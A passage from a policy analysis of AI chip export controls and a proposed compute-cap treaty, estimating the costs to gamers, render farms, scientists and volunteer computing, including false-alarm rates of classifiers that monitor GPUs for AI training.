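| H800 | H100 | 64-bit speed from 33.5 to 1 trillion operations per second; links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second |
| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | 11% fewer processor blocks |
| RTX 5090D | RTX 5090 | 29% less speed in AI arithmetic |
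| RTX 5090D V2 | RTX 5090 | The same, plus memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes and 25% less memory bandwidth |

The H800 was the worst case for scientists. A rule aimed largely at AI led to a chip that was worse for simulation than for AI. The H800 kept the H100's full 16-bit speed but lost 97 percent of its 64-bit speed. Engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, later described the 64-bit cut as a measure to comply with the rules. The heat solver from the roofline example would take about two-thirds longer on an H800 than on an H100, because the slow 64-bit units, rather than memory, would limit its speed. A chemistry program that multiplies 64-bit matrices could slow down far more.

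The RTX 5090D, released in January 2025, has all of the RTX 5090's ordinary cores, but NVIDIA lowered its advertised AI speed from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations per second. Those figures are for 4-bit numbers and include the doubling from sparsity, so the export score is 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750. Reviewers found that games ran at practically the same speed on both cards. This gives some support to the idea of a chip that slows AI and spares other work, although a 29 percent reduction is much too small to prevent AI training.

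Seven months later, NVIDIA replaced it with the V2, which has smaller, slower memory. The United States had meanwhile begun to require licences for some chips based on memory bandwidth, and NVIDIA was probably responding to that. A film scene that needs 28 gigabytes of memory fits on an RTX 5090 but not on the V2, so a V2 owner would have to simplify the scene, move part of it to slower memory or buy a workstation card.

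### Supercomputers and simulation

A separate rule covers supercomputers in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. An exporter needs a licence for chips, computers and parts that it knows will go into one, even if they are ordinary products. The bureau defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and the space is about the size of a hall 20 metres square with a 3-metre ceiling.

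About 3,000 H100s reach 100 petaflops with their ordinary 64-bit units, or half as many if their tensor cores count. That threshold is around 90 to 190 times higher than the draft agreement's 16 H100s, and no university department would reach it by buying a few servers.

A large render farm could count as a supercomputer because of the 32-bit limit. At 104.8 trillion operations per second each, 1,909 RTX 5090s exceed 200 petaflops. The bureau says that supercomputers typically have thousands of cores joined by a fast network, such as Ethernet, which many render farms use. But only hardware within the stated volume counts towards the limit, so a render farm could stay below it by spreading its machines over several buildings, without losing much speed. A climate centre would have more trouble doing this.

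This definition is better for volunteer computing than the draft agreement's. The bureau states that it excludes computers connected over long distances through the internet. A Chinese Folding@home volunteer's computer would therefore not become part of a supercomputer, however many others joined.

This rule restricts simulation deliberately. The bureau refers to China's use of supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other advanced weapons. The same equations describe air flow around a missile and an airliner, so even a perfect classifier for separating simulation from AI would not help a civilian laboratory. The laboratory would have to show what it was simulating and for whom.

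The restrictions extend to maintenance. One company asked the bureau to allow servicing and replacement parts for equipment it had legally exported before October 2022. The bureau refused because parts are important to keeping the machines running. Another commenter complained that the rule could prohibit shipping a standard laptop if someone used it in a supercomputer. The bureau replied that the definition was clear, which did not really answer the complaint. The bureau also contradicted itself in its published answer on stand-alone data storage, stating that such equipment is not a component of a computer and then that it counts as a component under the rule.

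In 2015, the United States denied Intel a licence to supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou that was then the fastest in the world. Chinese engineers developed their own accelerators instead, and the upgraded machine entered the TOP500 ranking in 2018. That suggests a delay of up to three years, though some of it may have had other causes. The ranking doesn't show which simulations scientists postponed, ran at lower resolution or moved elsewhere.

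An older export limit on whole computers also affects mainly science, because it is based on 64-bit speed. PC Gamer reports that NVIDIA's eight-GPU H100 server exceeds the limit of 70 weighted teraflops, while an RTX 4090D does not. With the rule's weighting of 0.9, the server comes to 8 × 33.5 × 0.9 ≈ 241 weighted teraflops and the RTX 4090D to about 1.

### Ordinary server processors

General-purpose processors, or CPUs, coordinate a computer's work and run most software that does not use a GPU. The bureau probably did not mean to include them in its AI chip controls, as CSET argues in a later analysis. The bureau left CPUs off its list of intended targets but named them in a separate anti-terrorism control updated at the same time. The AI chip limits still apply to any chip with a high enough score, and recent CPUs contain units for multiplying matrices.

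CSET's researchers examined more than 900 products and found 13 Intel Xeon server processors that probably required advance notice before export to China. Four other chips (three from Tachyum and one from Tesla) might have needed a full licence. Hospitals, banks and universities use server processors like the Xeons for many kinds of work.

Whether a CPU crosses the line can depend on how one calculates its speed. Suppose a processor has 64 cores, each able to perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, and its silicon covers 1,500 square millimetres. These figures are close to those of a top Xeon from 2023. If all the cores run at a boosted speed of 2.9 billion cycles per second, the score is

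2,048 × 64 × 2.9 ÷ 1,000 × 8 ≈ 3,041,

with a density of 2.0. That puts it in the class that needs advance notice, which begins at a score of 2,400 and a density of 1.6. At a basic speed of 1.9 billion cycles, the same processor scores 1,992 with a density of 1.3, and no restriction applies. CSET asked the bureau to say which speed counts. Its own analysis used the boosted speed where available.

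CSET expected Intel and AMD to make versions for China by disabling the units responsible. The effect on non-AI work would depend heavily on which units they disabled. A fluid simulation could do without matrix units, which mostly handle low-precision numbers. Many scientific programs would slow down without vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once, including 64-bit numbers.

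CSET also warned that Chinese customers might turn to domestic processors even for uncontrolled models, for fear of being cut off later. These lost sales were a prediction, unlike the rule's documented effect on 17 chips. Intel earned 27 percent of its 2023 revenue in China, but that figure covers all its products and does not measure sales lost because of the rule.

### NVIDIA's own rule against data centres

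A company can restrict consumer cards without any law. In late 2017, NVIDIA added a clause to the licence for its GeForce drivers, the software that a gaming card needs to work properly. The clause prohibited using the drivers in data centres for anything except blockchain processing, such as cryptocurrency mining. Taken literally, it ruled out rendering films there.

NVIDIA did not define a data centre in the clause. After complaints, it said it did not intend to stop non-commercial use or other research below data-centre scale. That was reassuring for a university group with a few gaming cards in a server, but it was a statement of intent, and the group still had to guess what NVIDIA would count as a data centre. A university with hundreds of cards in its central machine room had less reason to expect the same tolerance.

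Commercial render farms had no such assurance. They could buy workstation or data-centre cards instead, but at a much higher price. IAPS estimates that top gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre cards and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. The farms that obeyed the clause probably paid the most, since many others kept advertising GeForce cards openly, which suggests that NVIDIA rarely enforced it against them.

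IAPS recommends that NVIDIA go further by voiding warranties and refusing support when it suspects that someone is using gaming cards in data centres in countries of concern. This would presumably affect a Chinese render farm as much as an AI company, because the proposal depends on where the cards are, not what they compute.

### The rules in December 2026

American policy has moved back and forth since 2023. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government now allows H200 exports to China case by case, but that NVIDIA has stopped selling the chip there. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued another interim rule, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes as the first policy response to a scandal involving NVIDIA's Jensen Huang.

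Congress is also close to writing chip controls into law. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips comparable to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. NVIDIA also uses the name Blackwell for its current gaming cards, so the effect on players depends on how the final text defines the chips. The act also targets Chinese AI firms that remotely use advanced chips in foreign data centres. If its wording covers Chinese customers in general, it would also affect Chinese studios that rent GPUs abroad for rendering.

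The Chip Security Act would add tracking. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism for covered chips in foreign countries, to check whether smugglers have diverted them. Periodic inspections or inventories would suffice. Company statements and signals that reveal a chip's location are other options, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

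The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Stronger mechanisms could follow a government assessment, perhaps four years after the Act passes. None of the mechanisms that Rehman and Newsroom America describe would examine what a chip is computing, so a film studio would have to reveal where its cards are but not its films.

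Supporters say that the Act concerns only data-centre chips, but that depends on how it defines a covered product. The bill of May 2025 referred to existing export categories, including the one for advanced chips. That category includes gaming chips that score 4,800 or more, such as the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, even though they qualify for the lighter procedure. The supporters' claim would be true only if the final text excluded chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

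Without such an exclusion, the Act would affect more non-AI users than the licence rules do. A British animator can receive an RTX 5090 today without an export licence. But the committee's version of the Act applies to covered products exported to any foreign country, so the exporter or seller might have to verify that the card was still in Britain. The Act would not affect an American animator unless NVIDIA built location verification into every card.

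NVIDIA is introducing some tracking without waiting for Congress. Faisal reports that the company will require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use software that can track processors for government audits. An artist who rents a GPU from one of them could be rendering on a tracked chip whether or not the Act passes.

### Differences from a domestic or worldwide cap

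When the RTX 4090 became hard to get in China, players kept the cards they already owned and could buy the slightly slower RTX 4090D. The draft agreement would not leave buyers that alternative. It counts the total capacity of a cluster, so 54 RTX 4090Ds would exceed its limit if a regulator scored each card by its fastest mode. The export rules allow a Chinese studio to buy any number of these cards until its cluster approaches the size of a supercomputer.

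The restrictions also did not apply to most of the world's users. A laboratory in Germany or a film studio in Canada could still buy the original chips, and NVIDIA could keep designing them for those customers. Under a worldwide cap, a scientist could not avoid the limit by joining a project abroad, and a small country's weather service could not rent unrestricted capacity from a neighbour. The modest losses from the RTX 4090D are therefore weak evidence of how much users would lose under a worldwide cap.

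The export cases also provide no error rate for monitoring how GPUs are used. Customs officers can check a model number and an address, and the rules for gaming cards require little more. Nobody had to decide whether an RTX 4090 in Shanghai was training a neural network or rendering graphics, so these controls never tested the classifiers that a use-based exemption would depend on.

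## Estimates of what misclassification would cost

Inspectors who monitor chips can make several kinds of mistakes, some much more harmful than others. If they flag a lawful job and ask about it, the owner loses a few hours answering questions. If they stop the job, the owner also loses machine time and may miss a deadline. A hardware threshold can deny a lawful owner the chips altogether, and a better classifier would not reduce that loss. If inspectors miss unlawful training, the agreement fails at its main purpose. A more sensitive detection system catches more of that training but also flags more lawful jobs.

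### False alarms among 100,000 chips

Suppose inspectors monitor 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 are training networks unlawfully. Rahman and Tajdari measured 98.9 percent detection and 3.06 percent false positives. At those rates, one check of every chip gives

1,000 × 0.989 = 989 true alarms and

99,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,029 false alarms.

Three in four alarms are false. The table repeats the sum under other assumptions.

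| Assumption | Alarms on unlawful training | Alarms on lawful work | Share on lawful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of chips train unlawfully | 989 | 3,029 | 75% |
| 0.1% train unlawfully | 99 | 3,057 | 97% |
| 1% train unlawfully, with the best disguise tested | 426 | 3,029 | 88% |
| 1% train unlawfully and 10% train lawfully | 989 | 12,613 | 93% |

Lawful chips outnumber unlawful ones so heavily that even a small error rate on them produces most of the alarms. In the original experiment, 97.39 percent of the flagged windows came from training, but training made up about 54 percent of all the windows. If it had made up 1 percent, the same classifier would have been right in only a quarter of its alarms.

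The last row matters because the draft agreement allows anyone to train below 10²² FLOP. A classifier that flags a student's small image network is correct, but inspectors still have to find out how large the run is.

Police and border agencies have the same difficulty when they screen travellers by algorithm. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that even extremely accurate mass surveillance is bound to produce many false positives, which expose people to violations of privacy, data protection and the right to a judicial remedy. It recommends telling the public how often the systems are wrong, which a chip agreement could easily require too.

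### Repeated checks, alarm rules and human review

The calculation above covers a single 30-second check. A monitor that ran all day would make 2,880 checks per chip, and each lawful chip would cause about 88 false alarms a day on average. If errors were independent from one check to the next, half of the lawful chips would trigger a false alarm within about 11 minutes. If the classifier always misread the same few programs, 3 percent of the lawful chips would trigger false alarms all day and the rest would trigger none.

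A stricter alarm rule helps only if the classifier's errors are independent. Kimpson's rule raises an alarm when three windows out of five look suspicious. With independent errors, it would cut the false-positive rate from 3.06 to 0.027 percent, or about 27 chips in 100,000, and still catch practically all undisguised training. But if the classifier consistently mistakes one renderer for training, the rule makes no difference to anyone who uses that renderer.

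Real errors probably fall somewhere in between. Even with the three-in-five rule, Kimpson's classifier raised three alarms in 28 minutes of declared text generation. The declared-work check raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but on 100,000 chips that rate would mean about 11,000 false alarms per hour. The rate is based on a single event, so the true number could be several times higher or much lower.

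Combining a long recording into one decision may work better than thousands of short checks. In simulations, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* allowed false alarms on 0.1 percent of runs. Operators using the best disguise could hide training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a day the method still caught at least 87 percent of their runs. Among 1,000 facilities, 10 of them unlawful, those rates would produce about nine true alarms and one false one. But the lawful work in this test was inference, and a non-AI simulation with a rhythm like that of training could set off the alarm every day.

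Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms. Suppose a reviewer spends an hour on each alarm, clears 95 percent of the false ones and wrongly clears 5 percent of the true ones. The 4,018 alarms in the first calculation would shrink to 940 true and 151 false, so 86 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct. Reviewing the alarms from a single check of each chip would take one reviewer about 100 working weeks.

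Cloud companies already deal with false alarms, though at a much lower rate than the 75 percent that treaty inspectors would start with. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that 11.0 percent of the incidents reported by automatic monitors were false alarms, compared with 6.6 percent of those reported by people. Engineers lost time on these false alarms and got to the real incidents later.

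All these estimates use error rates measured in the laboratory, which may not hold in real data centres. Rahman and Tajdari tested few non-AI programs, and a data centre that mainly runs film rendering or climate models could have a much higher or lower false-positive rate.

### Costs for three users

The estimates below spread the purchase price of the chips over four years of continuous use and leave out buildings and other equipment. They assume that answering an inspector's questions takes four hours of staff time at $100 an hour, or $400.

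**A render farm on a deadline.** The farm has 60 RTX 5090s that cost $4,000 each, for a total of $240,000, or about $164 per day over four years. A job that needs 10 days of rendering is due in 12. The studio's 20 artists, who are paid $400 a day each, can't continue until the frames are ready.

If inspectors stop the farm for five days, the idle cards cost only $822. But the job finishes three days late, and keeping 20 artists waiting at $400 a day each costs $24,000. The studio could avoid the delay by renting 4,320 card-hours elsewhere, which would be worthwhile at any price below $5.56 per card-hour, almost 50 times what the farm's own cards cost per hour. Artists who had other work to do would reduce the loss, and a penalty clause in the contract would add to it.

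Such a farm would probably be flagged often. If errors were independent, a single check of all 60 cards would have an 85 percent chance of flagging at least one.

The hardware threshold would do more lasting damage. To stay within the draft's memory limit, the farm would have to give up 20 cards, and jobs that now take 10 days would take 15.

A research group might have a year's allocation of 50,000 GPU-hours on a university cluster of 24 H100s. The notes to the treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website give a price of around $500,000 for 16 H100s in mid-2025. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is about $0.89 per GPU-hour, or about $45,000 for the whole allocation.

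If inspectors stop an eight-GPU simulation 12 hours after it last saved its results, the group loses 96 GPU-hours, worth $86. If they suspend the group's work for the last two months of the year, it would lose 8,333 GPU-hours, worth about $7,400, and have no time left to catch up. The silicon-surface study described earlier used less than half that much computing in total. The university could extend the deadline, but another group would then have to wait.

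**A volunteer project.** Ten thousand people each lend an RTX 5070 for four hours a day. By NVIDIA's specifications the card performs about 30.9 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so the average contribution is

10,000 × 30.9 × 4 ÷ 24 = 51,500 trillion operations per second.

If a rule closed the project, its organisers would need about 490 RTX 5090s to replace the volunteers' computing power. The cards would cost nearly $2 million and draw about 280 kilowatts, and electricity would add roughly $250,000 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Together, they would also count as a covered cluster. The estimate assumes that the project's software runs equally efficiently on both cards.

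False alarms could shrink the project even if it stayed legal. Suppose someone did monitor home computers once a week and every volunteer who received a warning left. If the errors were independent, 80 percent of the volunteers would be gone after a year. If the classifier misclassified only certain cards or programs, the project would lose about 300 volunteers at the start and few after that.

In all three cases, most of the loss comes from a missed date or from having to pay for something that used to be free. The idle chips are a small part of it.

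### What earlier shortages cost

Two recent shortages show what people do when they can't get the hardware they want. The first ran from 2020 to 2022, when people stuck at home during the pandemic bought more computers, cryptocurrency miners wanted the same cards as gamers, and factories could not keep up. In spring 2021 many new cards sold for two or three times their list price. AI had little to do with this shortage, so it is evidence about scarcity in general. Matteo Rinaldi, an engineering professor quoted by Northeastern Global News (2026), called the second shortage "more structural".

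That shortage, which began in late 2025, is of memory chips, which every graphics card needs. The link to AI is well documented. Reuters (2025) interviewed almost 40 people, including 17 executives at chipmakers and distributors, and described a supply crisis driven by orders from NVIDIA and the large technology companies. According to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, data centres were on course to take about 70 percent of the world's memory output in 2026. OpenAI alone had reportedly secured agreements for up to 40 percent of global production of DRAM, the working memory in computers. According to IDC (2025), a market research company, every silicon wafer used to make memory for an NVIDIA AI chip is one that a phone or laptop maker can't have.

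Players are facing higher prices for memory and graphics cards. An early TechSpot article found that 64 gigabytes of computer memory had risen from as little as $200 at the start of 2025 to nearly $500. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that graphics card prices then rose 35 percent in three months. In October 2026 the cheapest RTX 5050 in American shops rose from $310 to $420, 68 percent above its list price.

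Many players delayed buying graphics cards. *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026) reports that 11.22 million cards shipped in the third quarter of 2026, down 9.9 percent from the second. Shipments usually rise 13.6 percent in the third quarter, which would have meant about 14.1 million cards. Some of the 2.9 million shortfall came from people who had bought earlier because they expected prices to rise. *Global AI boom takes its toll on Singapore's chip sector* (Fok, 2026) reports that repair shops in Singapore lost business as customers delayed upgrades.

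Evidence on the cost to studios is limited. Key Code Media's *Memory Shortage 2026* reports much higher prices for the workstations that broadcasters and post-production teams use, but the company sells such systems and benefits when customers order early. IBTimes UK's *PC Gamers Warn of 2026 GPU Shortages* predicts that game studios will hesitate to make games that need better cards than players can afford.

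**Laboratories.** UBC ARC (2026), the research computing service at the University of British Columbia, reported in February 2026 that prices had risen by more than 50 percent in two months. After a 50 percent rise, a $100,000 grant buys what about $67,000 bought before. Delivery times had grown from two or three weeks to as long as five months, or 14 percent of a three-year grant, and the service warned researchers that they might miss their funders' deadlines. At the university's Okanagan campus, UBCO IT's *Rising Memory Costs and Supply Delays* forecast that servers would cost 20 to 40 percent more and take 12 to 26 weeks or longer to arrive. UC Riverside's *Computer Purchasing Reminder* (2026) gave lead times of 6 to 14 weeks in June.

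AI Productivity's *AI's Hunger for Memory Chips Is Forcing Scientists to Scale Back Research* summarises a Nature report about a plant pathologist in eastern India who now studies fewer crops because her cloud computing bills grew too large. The Week's *RAMageddon is ravaging the tech industry* quotes the report's finding that the memory chip shortage was causing problems for laboratories that already struggled to get powerful computers.

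AI demand clearly explains the memory shortage, and therefore most of what the universities saw, but it explains less of what gamers paid for cards. An analyst in Tom's Hardware's *PC Partner warns of rising GPU prices and budget card shortages* suggests that card makers raised prices by more than their memory costs. The RTX 5050's price jump in the United States also needs a local explanation, because the card became only a little more expensive that month in most of the other countries TechSpot checked.

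### Whether an AI cap would make chips cheaper

Non-AI users are thus already losing hardware to AI companies, even without a treaty. A cap on AI could return some of it. If data centres take 70 percent of all memory and a cap halved their demand, the supply left for everyone else would rise from 30 to 65 percent of world output. Existing AI chips might also become available for other work, such as climate simulations, which an H100 can run very well.

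The benefit would probably arrive slowly, though. By 20 November 2026 the Nasdaq had fallen 18 percent from its October record and NVIDIA had lost about $2.7 trillion in value, but *AI Stock Crash* (Petrov, 2026) found that memory and graphics card prices had kept rising all month. This is only weak evidence of a delay, since AI companies can keep buying chips while their shares fall. Long contracts are a more serious obstacle to a quick benefit. *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026) reports that Micron, one of the three big memory makers, has already committed most of next year's supply.

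A treaty could void those contracts, and prices might then fall quickly. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility of overcapacity even without a treaty. But chip companies that lost their main customers would have less money to develop new products, so gamers and scientists might get cheaper cards for a few years and slower progress afterwards.

The size of the effect also depends on what the cap restricts. The draft agreement stops large training runs but lets companies keep running old models, which takes a lot of memory. Lower prices would also be little help to a university that is not allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents in its own machine room.

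### Working on chips in another building

Supporters reply that the university can use its chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. Whether remote access is good enough depends on the work.

The reply is convincing for batch work, meaning rendering and simulation that run unattended. Scientists have used distant supercomputers for decades, and commercial farms render films remotely. The main inconvenience is moving data. A 500-gigabyte film scene takes about 67 minutes to upload at one gigabit per second and 11 hours at 100 megabits per second, so a studio with a poor connection would face delays every day.

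The draft calls on states to keep AI chips apart from other chips where possible, which would complicate the many simulations that divide their work between GPUs and ordinary processors in the same room. According to the website's notes, this separation isn't strictly necessary and might cause more inconvenience than it saves.

**Interactive work.** An artist who turns a 3D model with a mouse expects the picture to follow immediately. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip to a facility 500 kilometres away adds at least 5 milliseconds to each response. Compressing and decompressing the picture might add another 10, for a total delay of about one frame at 60 frames per second. Most people can tolerate that while modelling or editing. At 3,000 kilometres, the fibre alone adds 30 milliseconds, and precise work becomes unpleasant.

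Compression is a problem for people who judge colour or fine detail, but an uncompressed 4K picture at 24 bits per pixel and 60 frames per second needs about 12 gigabits per second for each artist, far more than an ordinary office connection carries. Game developers would be the worst off, because they need to know how a game feels on a card like the player's, and a remote chip adds a delay that the player would not have.

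**Confidential data.** Under the draft, the owner of a small cluster might have to use a shared facility where inspectors can ask to rerun jobs. A car maker's crash simulations or an unreleased film would be valuable to anyone who copied them there. Many studios and manufacturers already trust cloud companies with their files, so confidentiality doesn't rule out using outside computers, but those customers chose the company, negotiated the contract and can leave. Some cluster owners have also promised their own customers that certain data will never leave the building.

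Remote access to graphics cards in a monitored facility would not help volunteer computing projects. These projects get cheap computing because volunteers already own the cards for other uses, such as gaming, and pay for the electricity. If the cards were moved there, their owners couldn't play games on them at home, and somebody else would have to pay for the power.

For the other users, the inconvenience might be temporary. According to the website's notes, monitoring built into the chips could eventually let owners keep them on their own premises. The notes' estimate is two to five years for development, plus perhaps one or two more to refit existing chips. Another option in the notes is to consolidate the largest data centres first, which would give a small studio more time to prepare but would also give a state longer to hide chips.

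### The dispute over acceptable losses

The supporters' case is that all these losses are small beside the catastrophe they want to prevent. Suppose a treaty cost non-AI users $100 billion a year, far more than the examples above would suggest. Value each of the 8 billion people alive at $10 million, somewhat less than American regulators use when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its price. The treaty would then be worth its cost if it reduced the yearly chance of human extinction by

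$100 billion ÷ (8 billion × $10 million) = 0.00000125,

or one in 800,000. MIRI's researchers believe that the danger is enormously greater than that. For someone who shares their view, even half of it, the delays to films and simulations are no reason to reject the treaty.

A critic can accept the arithmetic and still object to how it is used, because at those odds it would also justify banning all computers. It supports some restriction if the risk is real, but it can't show that 16 H100-equivalents is a better limit than 64, or that inspectors should stop a suspicious job before asking about it. Settling these questions requires comparing the extra safety from a stricter rule with the extra harm it causes.

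A limit of 64 H100-equivalents, for example, would exempt the 60-card render farm and the 24-chip university cluster. But an unmonitored owner would then need six months instead of two years to reach the level at which the draft bans all training, and 18 days instead of 73 to reach the lower limit for further training of older models. This is a good argument for the stricter limit, especially if algorithms keep improving.

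The critics' greater fear is surveillance. Besides the declarations, sales records and interviews already described, the website's notes suggest police investigations to find hidden clusters. An electrical current probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's would probably add continuous monitoring on site. Each of these measures would mostly affect people who don't train AI, because they far outnumber those who do. Officials could also later use the same system to look for things other than AI.

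Critics also expect the limits to tighten. The notes already mention a revision to 8 H100-equivalents. At that level, 21 RTX 5090s would exceed the memory limit, so the small studio with 18 cards would become a covered cluster if it bought three more. Supporters can reply that enforcement limits how low the threshold can go in practice, because clusters of fewer than 100 chips would be quite difficult to find, according to the notes. This is only partly reassuring, because a government determined to enforce a lower limit would have to search more homes and offices.

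Compensation could settle part of the dispute. If inspectors checked the 100,000 chips once a week and paid $400 for each false alarm, the bill would be about $63 million a year, or 2 percent of what that many H100s cost in 2025. This is affordable if an alarm leads only to questions. If each alarm instead stopped a different owner's work for five days, and each stop cost as much as the render farm's did, the bill for a single week of alarms would be about $75 million.
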